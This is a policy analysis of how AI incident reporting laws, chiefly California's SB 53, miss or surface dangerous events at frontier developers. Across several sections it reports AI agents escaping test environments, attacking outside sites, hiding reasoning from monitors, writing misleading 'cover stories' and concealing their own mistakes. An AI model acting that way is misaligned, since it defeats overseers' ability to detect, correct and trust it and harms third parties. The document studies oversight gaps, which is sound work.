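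Confidential reports reduce the reaction to bad findings without excusing developers from testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They accept that this can't and shouldn't stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluators who work inside a developer, says that developers may be more willing to host private reviews, but that outsiders can't assess the reviews' scope or quality and the company faces no public pressure to fix what reviewers find.

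One compromise in that paper would let the company block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the review's existence, date and purpose. Another would give the company a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators kept control of the text. The second would tell legislators much more, but even the first would stop a company from pretending that no review took place. If several companies blocked reports, officials would know where to ask questions.

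Limited immunity reduces only the part of the reaction that the government controls. If regulators account for 15 of the 40 units, waiving their penalties reduces the reaction to 25 and the company tests. If they account for only 5, the remaining 35 units from customers and private lawsuits still deter the company from testing. Immunity should probably cover a broken promise that a company discovers on its own, reports promptly and corrects, but not any harm it caused to others. The EPA's experience suggests keeping some inspections as well, because companies that never expect one have less reason to report their own violations.

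Stricter liability could also remove the advantage of ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell find that if companies must compensate every victim regardless of how careful they were, it no longer matters to consumers whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, and companies' prices reflect what they know about the risk. This works for a defective appliance, but it works badly for a catastrophe that costs far more than the company owns, because the company can't pay for all of the harm and so has too little reason to look for the danger.

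Outside testers give a company less reason to skip a test, since they may run it themselves and publish the result. But testers can lose their accounts or face legal threats if their work breaches the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research in the public interest, and not to close the accounts of people who do it. Testers would have to follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. The paper's most important condition is that the company alone should not decide who acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed the company to do so.

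These promises would be voluntary, so a company could withdraw them after an embarrassing report. A statute would be more dependable, and under it someone other than the company would have to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be doing research. Even such a statute would not give outsiders access to a company's internal models.

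## What do the reporting regimes leave unobserved?

Officials hear about a troubling event at an AI company only if somebody detects it, recognizes that it matters and tells the people responsible for reporting, who must then decide that it fits the legal definition and file a report. Events drop out at every step, even at companies that want to comply. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of losses for public databases of AI incidents, which depend mostly on news stories.

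Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 troubling events happen in a year. Developers detect 50% of them and escalate 40% of those. Of the escalated events, 10% fit the legal definition, and developers report 80% of those, so officials receive 16 reports.

| Step | Events remaining | Events lost | What could recover them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 500 | 500 | Better monitoring, inspection |
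| Recognition and escalation | 200 | 300 | Internal reporting channels, whistleblowers |
| Legal definition | 20 | 180 | A wider definition |
| Reporting | 16 | 4 | Enforcement |

Fines for failing to report can recover only the last four events, so with perfect compliance officials would receive 20 reports instead of 16. A definition that covered half of the escalated events would bring in 80. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI, but in hospitals, too, most events dropped out early in the process, because staff did not think they were reportable.

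### Counts without denominators

If developers improved their monitoring until they detected all 1,000 events, officials would receive 32 reports, twice as many as before, although nothing had become more dangerous. The number would also double if companies ran twice as many agents, or if each agent misbehaved twice as often. Officials would want to respond differently in each case, but they can't tell from the number of reports which one has occurred.

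The share of events that reaches officials is unlikely to stay the same from year to year for now, so a change in the count of reported events may not reflect a change in how many occur. California's first annual summary of incidents will be a poor baseline for later ones because companies searched their old records much harder after the summer of 2026.

The number of harmful chatbot responses can rise even as their rate falls, as estimates by Mengesha and colleagues show. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. Conversations with such a response rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Their share of all conversations in which users sought support fell from 60% to 33%, because the total grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million.

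These estimates rest on little data and depend heavily on one statistic from OpenAI, that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this figure to every company's chatbot. After rough allowances for error, they put a 59% probability on their conclusion that bad responses per conversation were decreasing and a 10% probability on an increase. In the remaining 32% of cases, the trend was too weak to classify as either. A count of news reports would have been much weaker evidence, because one large public database contained only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary.

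Frontier developers' internal tests raise the same problem. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including escapes from test environments and attempts to bypass monitors. Some came from tests meant to provoke bad behavior, and most had caused no known real-world harm. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, models could have misbehaved in 10% of runs if there were 200,000 runs, or in 1% if there were 2 million.

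A reporting rule could fix this fairly easily by requiring the number of runs, hours or users beside every count. Some developers already publish rates. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. The UK AI Security Institute also published the number of runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Without the number of runs, readers could not have ruled out that Mythos 5 had the higher count only because the institute tested it more.

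### What the developers themselves miss

Criminologists call crimes missing from official records the "dark figure". Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the idea to AI agents and find known undercounts in nearly every source they used. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four incidents the company eventually disclosed. Hugging Face's first automated scan found a quarter of the secrets, such as access credentials, that a later reconstruction recovered. Outside researchers moved the date of the earliest known agent activity back from May 2026 to March, and possibly to November 2025.

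OpenAI's monitor covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases. In one case, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had been leaving themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, which the monitor detected after six weeks. If a monitor checks a random 20% of samples and recognizes every instance in them, a behavior that occurs in ten samples has about an 11% chance of escaping notice (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A behavior that occurs in only one sample has an 80% chance. Partial monitoring is therefore poor at finding rare events, which are the main concern of a law about catastrophes, although it is reasonably good at finding repeated behavior.

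Detection may also become harder as models improve. Unnamed employees told Axios in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid the written reasoning that monitors rely on, or wrote a misleading "cover story".

A company cannot report what it has not noticed, but a rule could require it to disclose how much it monitors. If officials knew that a company had monitored 20% of its training runs, they would give its report of no incidents less weight than the same report from a company that had monitored all of them.

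Estimating how many events a monitor missed takes a second search. Epidemiologists make this kind of estimate with a method called capture-recapture. Suppose a company's monitor finds 60 troubling events in a month of records, inspectors searching the same records separately find 50, and 20 events appear on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the inspectors' 50 events, or 40%, so its 60 events are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 150. The two searches together found 90, which leaves about 60 that neither found. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If some events are hard for anyone to spot, both searches will tend to miss them and the true total will be higher than 150, but an inspector could still use the estimate as a minimum.

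### Models that never leave the company

California's main regular source of information about a model before its release is the developer's confidential summary of catastrophic risk from internal use. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to summarize "any assessment" of this risk but does not specify what the assessment must examine. A page stating that the company had considered the risk and found it low might satisfy this requirement.

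Few people will read these summaries, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office's annual public report doesn't have to cover anything beyond critical safety incidents, so it might not mention internal use. The statute lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The legislators who would write any later rule on internal use may therefore never see the evidence California collects about it.

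Charnock and colleagues propose much fuller disclosures about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as doing AI research, generating training data or testing other models. The proposal covers these models even if the company also sells them. From a longer list, they pick the four questions they think offer the most benefit for the least burden and risk.

| Question for the developer | What officials could learn | Possible harm from publishing the answer |
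|---|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviors do you monitor, and how will you respond? | Whether the company has a plan before something goes wrong | A weak plan damages the company's reputation |
| How do your internal models' abilities differ from those of your public models? | Whether a sudden jump in ability has occurred | Competitors speed up their own work |
| What safeguards apply to internal models? | Whether precautions match the danger | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade them |
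| What share of changes to your training process does a human expert review? | How far AI systems shape their successors unchecked | Competitors learn how the company works |

The longer list covers how long agents work without human direction, who can use the internal models, and what share of the company's computing power goes to running them. A rise in that share would be useful evidence on whether AI is taking over AI research, one of the main points on which critics dispute *AI 2027*. But competitors who saw the share rise might feel they had to raise their own. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the exact numbers only to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also want a new report after every significant change, and at least every 90 days.

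Companies have already published some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, and that it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely inside the company. Companies seem able to disclose this much detail without giving away much to competitors.

The case for covering internal models became stronger in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in tests. Some employees wanted to stop releasing the most capable models and keep them for internal use. This could keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but under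 SB 53 the public would then receive no model report on the most capable systems. People would learn about those systems mainly from what the company chose to announce, as they did when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

A legislature could change this by making the model report due when a company starts using a model widely, even if it never sells the model. SB 53 already requires a framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally". Legislators would have to define "extensively", perhaps by the number of employees using the model or the hours agents run, because a company might otherwise describe months of heavy use as a trial.

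Better reports would still be hard to verify, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Between February and March 2026, METR tried a more demanding method, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running on their own without human knowledge, at least on a small scale. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Officials could not have learned any of this from summaries supplied by the four companies.

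### Smaller developers and modified models

SB 53 imposes no duties on developers below its computing threshold. The state encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

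Outsiders may not know which companies SB 53 covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one. Yet Anthropic had already published a compliance framework, so public knowledge was a poor guide to coverage. A simple registration requirement would solve this. For example, a company could notify the state once it had used a tenth of the threshold amount of compute, which would also show how many developers were close to the threshold.

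Registration would not reveal which small models have dangerous abilities. Finding those models requires testing, and a government institute could test any model that the public can download or buy, whoever made it.

Someone who downloads a powerful open-weight model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training probably has no duty to report anything under SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. The original developer may never learn of the modification, because the copy runs on somebody else's computer. Requiring every hobbyist to report changes would be impossible to enforce and would produce mostly useless paperwork. It would be more practical to have the original developer test the model with its safeguards removed before releasing the weights, and to have investigators record which model an attacker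 used when they can identify it.

### Countries without duties on developers

Most governments must deal with models built by foreign companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

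Where these countries do require incident reports, the reports usually go through systems built for other purposes, and the duty falls on organizations that use AI. A bank might report a failed service to its financial regulator, while a hospital using the same model might report an injury to a health agency. Neither agency would necessarily record the model's name, so both could miss that the two events had a common cause. Adding the model's name and version to existing forms would be a small change that would help even in countries with no power over the developer.

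Foreign developers may also give each country only what its law requires. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but supply full safety documents only in Europe, because extra documents cost little compared with building the model. Smaller countries could ask for copies of whatever the company has filed elsewhere. That would work for public documents and perhaps for European ones, but SB 53 has no provision for California to share its confidential reports with foreign governments.

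### What developers black out

SB 53 does not assign anyone to check developers' redactions in their published documents. Developers must keep the full text, which the attorney general could use in a later investigation. But at publication, readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contained a password or an alarming test result.

Somebody outside the company has to read the redacted text to judge whether a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they no longer have only the four companies' word. California could require an equivalent statement from an independent reviewer without making the redacted text public.

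Some information also needs protection only temporarily. Details of a security flaw or a product may no longer need protection once the flaw is fixed or the product is released. Charnock and colleagues suggest immediately giving regulators sensitive information about how an internal model relates to the company's other models, and publishing it after a delay. Legislators could apply this idea more widely by requiring developers to reconsider each redaction after a year.

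### Harm that builds up slowly

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could happen in a single incident. LawAI points out that if a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in different places over a year, the harm might never count as catastrophic. The law also has no procedure for combining related events that each fall below the threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found this gap in both California's law and the EU's AI Act, and found that neither law requires near misses to be reported.

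Incident reports suit events with a clear time and place, but they are poor at revealing harm that is private, gradual or hard to trace to AI. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, nobody sues, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

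A rule requiring companies to publish how often problems occur could help with some of these harms. By the researchers' figures, about 243 million Americans used a chatbot each week in December 2025. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that was roughly 365,000 people a week. Companies could publish how often such conversations occur and how often the model responds badly, using a fixed definition. They should not file an incident report on each conversation, because of both privacy and cost. OpenAI's single statistic made a national estimate possible, and comparable figures from Google and others would have made it much better.

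Companies can't supply such figures for harms they don't see, such as biased lending by a customer. Measuring those harms requires surveys, audits of the organizations that use AI, or studies of public records. Deliberate misuse is even harder to count, because attackers don't disclose it and victims rarely report attacks that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

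### What employees may report

Whistleblowers can reveal events that a company noticed but did not escalate, or decided not to report. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, SB 53 protects every employee who reports that the company has broken the law. For reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

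Suppose an engineer learns that agents keep escaping from a test environment, and the company correctly concludes that it need not report this. Because there is no violation to expose, the engineer is protected only if he is a covered employee and reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. He must therefore judge whether the problem could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and his career may depend on that judgment. LawAI expects the high threshold to discourage people from speaking up. By comparison, New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant danger to a single person.

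The law does not protect many of the people who would know about such problems. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the last amendment removed them from the bill. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and companies use them for safety testing. LawAI notes that outside evaluation companies also have no protection from retaliation, although they may be the only outsiders who see an internal model.

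A company that retaliates against an employee for reporting faces a fine of up to $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules. The employee can also sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages and predicts more lawsuits over what employees can recover. LawAI believes a successful employee would be entitled to damages, so the courts may have to decide.

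The internal channel may be more useful for learning than the right to sue. Large developers must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously, update them monthly, and share the concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The channel addresses the step where OpenAI's early warnings got lost before the Hugging Face attack, although a quarterly update could arrive too late. An employee may use the channel in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. If her anonymity fails and her evidence was weak, she may have no claim even though she followed the procedure.

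Legislators could extend these protections to contractors and evaluators, and to reports of near misses, without giving any agency new powers to inspect. Employees still could not report problems that nobody at the company had noticed, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken.

### Researchers, victims and insurers

Outside researchers can sometimes detect events that the developer missed, because agents leave traces on the public internet. Transluce studied a public service that records visits to websites and found agents probing data providers for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe one case in which an agent tried to attack an Australian health statistics agency minutes after the site had blocked a download, then got the same public file from a test server. None of the attacks worked, so the targets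 had little reason to notice them. Researchers can't see inside a company's isolated network, but their findings give officials something to compare with the company's account.

Victims see the damage but often can't identify the model behind it. SB 53 allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, but the reporting form must request the reasons the event qualifies as one. A small business that lost its data would struggle to explain how an unknown model demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. Public reporting would be more useful if the form only required a description of what happened and the office decided how to classify it.

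Insurers that cover cyberattacks have an advantage over every other outsider because they know how many customers they insure and can calculate a rate of claims. They also have a financial reason to find out what caused a loss. However, claims data is usually private, covers only insured losses and leaves out near misses. A state could ask insurers to record whether AI was involved in a loss and to share totals, which might reveal trends in fraud or hacking years before a catastrophe. These totals would reveal almost nothing about internal models that had not yet harmed a customer.

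These channels depend more on luck and goodwill than inspections would. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticizes SB 53 for lacking independent audits, real-time monitoring and a dedicated regulator, all of which could help find events without waiting for a report.

### Reasons to leave some things unreported

Security is the strongest reason for secrecy. An attacker could use an exact description of a monitor to avoid it, and a future model might learn to do the same if the description ended up in its training data. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training methods that shape a model's behavior, which companies can usually discuss safely, and safeguards that catch particular violations, which they often can't. Confidential reports also carry a risk, because a single database of every developer's unfixed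 weaknesses would be an attractive target for a foreign government. It may be safer to leave the most sensitive records at the company and let inspectors read them there.

Trade secrets justify withholding some information from the public but rarely from a regulator. A new training method may be worth billions of dollars, and a company would have less reason to develop one if it had to publish it. But officials who want to know whether AI agents are escaping usually don't need to know how the company trained them.

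The cost argument is harder to assess. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come from setting up the first report, since large developers already have much of the material, but they give no estimate. Frequent reporting could also lead companies to rush their reports. SB 53 does not require developers to record how much staff time their reports take, so California will have little evidence of its own to answer companies that ask for lighter duties.

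## How does disclosed evidence become a later rule?

Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature an annual summary of critical safety incidents. Legislators have no duty to act on it. Evidence can also lead to rules in other ways, which differ mainly in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

### Reports, advice and regulations

Legislators can easily ignore an annual report, because the old law stays in force unless one of them turns the report into a bill, both houses pass it and the governor signs it. California's summary may also contain little they can use, because the office must anonymize and aggregate the incidents. The state decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, so the total could be close to zero. Legislators could take that as good news or as a sign that the threshold is too high. The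 office may also send them individual incident reports after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, and these would be more useful than a total. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will at least include recommendations for changing the law.

California's Department of Technology must separately advise the Legislature on which models and developers SB 53 should cover. That advice does not have to address the definition of a critical safety incident, the definition that failed in July 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final law the department's advice takes effect only if the Legislature votes for it.

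Delegated rulemaking avoids that vote. New York's new office can decide on its own to require more information after an incident. If it never does, companies have to provide only what the statute lists. California's emergency office has a much narrower power. It can accept compliance with a federal incident reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter, but it can't write a stricter rule of its own. In the European Union, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects in time.

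### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires somebody to reconsider a law by a certain date. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law every four years, starting in 2029. The Commission can comply by reporting that nothing needs to change. AI can also change a great deal in the four years between evaluations.

A sunset clause is stronger, because the provision expires unless legislators renew it. Whether this helps depends on what expires. If a reporting duty lapsed after three years, officials would stop receiving data just as they became able to compare one year with another. An expiry date would help if it applied to a ban on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft of such a ban by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. If Congress had passed it and then done nothing,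 the states would presumably have regained their powers after three years.

### Codes and technical standards

Disclosed evidence has a shorter path into Europe's code of practice than into any statute. The AI Office receives companies' Model Reports and incident reports and helps organize revisions of the code, so officials who learn that a commitment is too weak can press for a better one. But the code is voluntary, and a company that dislikes a new version can refuse to sign it, as Meta did with the first. If nobody revises the code, signatories will keep following the July 2025 text.

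A technical standard becomes a duty when a law or a regulator adopts it. The STREAM reporting standard isn't binding, but New York's office might be able to require the same details in model reports. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so they would have to address a new standard but not follow it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognized European standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If the standard isn't finished, companies and officials have to argue about the statute's general wording.

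### A trigger written in advance

All of these routes leave the hard decision until the evidence has arrived, when the affected companies have the most reason to dispute it. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, proposes deciding beforehand through if-then commitments, under which a developer delays release or further development until the promised safeguards are in place. Companies could make such commitments voluntarily, and regulators might later enforce them.

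Safety frameworks already contain many commitments of this kind, but the companies can rewrite them. A version in law might look like this:

- Measure: an evaluator chosen by the state gives a large developer's most capable internal model 1,000 runs of a set of tasks, and counts the runs in which the model gets around the controls meant to contain it.
- Threshold: ten or more such runs.
- Deadline: three days after the evaluator reports the count.
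- Consequence: the developer must disconnect every agent built on that model from the internet until a new test finds fewer than ten.

The measure fails if the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it, or if the developer has trained the model on similar tasks. People will also disagree about what counts as bypassing a control, since an agent that asks an employee for a password arguably hasn't bypassed one.

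Chance can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A model that escapes in 0.5% of runs has about a 3% chance of reaching ten escapes in 1,000 runs, and one that escapes in 1.5% has about a 7% chance of staying below ten. With only 100 runs and a threshold of one escape, these error rates would rise to about 39% and 22%, so a test that small would be a poor basis for such a severe consequence. The 1% threshold is also arbitrary. A company that ran a million agents at an escape rate of 0.9% would probably pass the test and still have about 9,000 escapes.

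Even a three-day deadline may be too slow, because OpenAI's agents had found new ways onto the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11. The deadline also starts only when the evaluator reports, which could be weeks after the company began using the model. A law could require the test before wide internal use, though companies would then want a guarantee that the evaluator would finish quickly.

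The consequence can fail if it is too easy to escape, for example by retaking the test until the model passes. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would have about a 20% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the rule should require the developer to show what it has changed before each new test. The consequence can also fail if it is too disruptive to enforce. Disconnecting a company's best agents could halt much of its work, and its customers, investors and employees would all ask officials for an exemption. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally when it no longer considered the promise achievable. A legislature can also repeal a trigger, although it would have to do so in public.

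### California moves from a request to recommendations

California changed course in 2026 without using any of these routes. On August 21, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

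OpenAI's proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, although the company presented its request as an effort to raise standards across the industry. The definition would probably not have covered an agent's first access to the internet in May, which was the better warning. OpenAI also made the request five days before it published its full account of the attack, so legislators received the proposal before most of the evidence.

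The company may also have had a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, a chief executive, thinks large companies could absorb the cost of such safeguards while competitors might not. OpenAI itself had said that the controls it was adding came at great cost and delayed its research. That burden would be a reason to limit the duty to large developers or to developers of especially capable models, but it doesn't count against monitoring itself.

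Governor Newsom acted next. In early September he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on verification organizations and AI auditors, neither of which makes a company use them. On September 18 he issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until November 16 to assess at least four further changes:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs, to carry out regular audits and evaluations
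- having such organizations verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported.

Some of these ideas came from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm, including a panic that began when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate, so he had political reasons to respond.

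The agencies' recommendations, released on November 18, went further than the order had asked. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agencies recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

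The proposal to cover all companies answers one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models. But the agencies had only 59 days, while the working group behind the report by Bommasani and colleagues had almost nine months. Mandatory outside testing would also need outside testers, and the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving verification organizations.

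| Step in 2026 | Evidence behind it | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, August 21 | The Hugging Face attack | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's voluntary one |
| Newsom's order, September 18 | Agents hacking other companies, in some cases undetected for months | Victims, developers' voluntary disclosures, journalists |
| | Apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI | The order gives no source |
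| | Calls for a slowdown from company leaders | Public statements |
| State recommendations, November 18 | "Dozens" of escapes and attacks on outside platforms | Largely voluntary disclosures and outsiders, perhaps also the attorney general's subpoena |
| | Companies' efforts to automate AI research | Mainly the companies' own public statements |

In his order, Newsom doesn't credit any report filed under SB 53 with revealing a danger. The Office of Emergency Services helped prepare the recommendations, so confidential filings may have influenced them without the public knowing. But the state had already said that the best-known incident did not have to be reported, and the recommendations appeared six weeks before the earliest possible date for the first annual summary.

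SB 53 still gave California a law to amend, though the reasons for amending it came mostly from elsewhere. For example, the proposal to verify safety frameworks makes sense only because SB 53 already requires companies to publish them.

The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised on November 19 to start working with the Legislature on them in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) also reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already had. If neither governor persuades the Legislature to act, companies will still report under the 2025 definitions.

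### Carnegie's advice on the existing law

The Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to implementing SB 53 eight days before California published its recommendations. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They expect three early choices to shape California's approach for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports.

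The Carnegie paper also calls on the state to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. The November recommendations address the same gaps with much stronger powers. Any disagreement is about timing. The Carnegie paper emphasizes evidence that will help policymakers decide in the coming months and years, while the state's advisers thought officials already knew enough to ask for standards and a shutdown power.

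SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect a lab or test a model, so the state could carry out all its duties under the law well and still be unable to check the most important claims companies make. The guide's description of "trust but verify" as an approach that lets government bodies check what companies claim therefore fits the policy Bommasani and colleagues proposed better than it fits SB 53.

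Some of Carnegie's advice could take effect without a vote, because Michael Chen, who helped write the guide, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Others have joined companies with an interest in how the state applies the law. Cuéllar, who helped lead the original working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, is at OpenAI. Both did the work before they moved, but the moves are still relevant when judging the guide's discussion of how much to ask of developers.

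### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would test the models | When the government could step in |
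|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | If it finds a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal approval before release | Independent verification organizations | Before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against others | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Before internal or external use, or in an emergency |

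The FRONTIER Act grew most directly out of the disclosure laws. Its July version required model cards, risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would have been roughly a national version of the state laws with an audit added. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, has not formally joined the new one.

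MONITOR and SAFE AI depend much less on what companies choose to report, because a model would have to pass an outside test. Decision-makers would have the evidence when they needed it, without waiting for a legislature to notice it. SAFE AI would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. The center could base those limits on what its evaluators saw inside the companies.

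The bills' supporters have relied mainly on incidents and expert opinion. In September, Schiff cited rogue agents that worked together and warnings from experts and industry executives (2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). State filings could hardly have supplied much more evidence, because California keeps its incident reports confidential.

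AI bills can easily stall in Congress. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI proposal (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) would add a further delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the proposal became law. Even if it passed in January 2027, companies would not face most of its rules until the middle of 2028.

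### Could disclosure become a substitute?

A modest disclosure law may make a stricter one less likely. Legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can answer each new proposal by asking for time to see how the existing law works. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October, arguing that passing a weak law while politicians are paying attention to AI could prevent a stronger one later.

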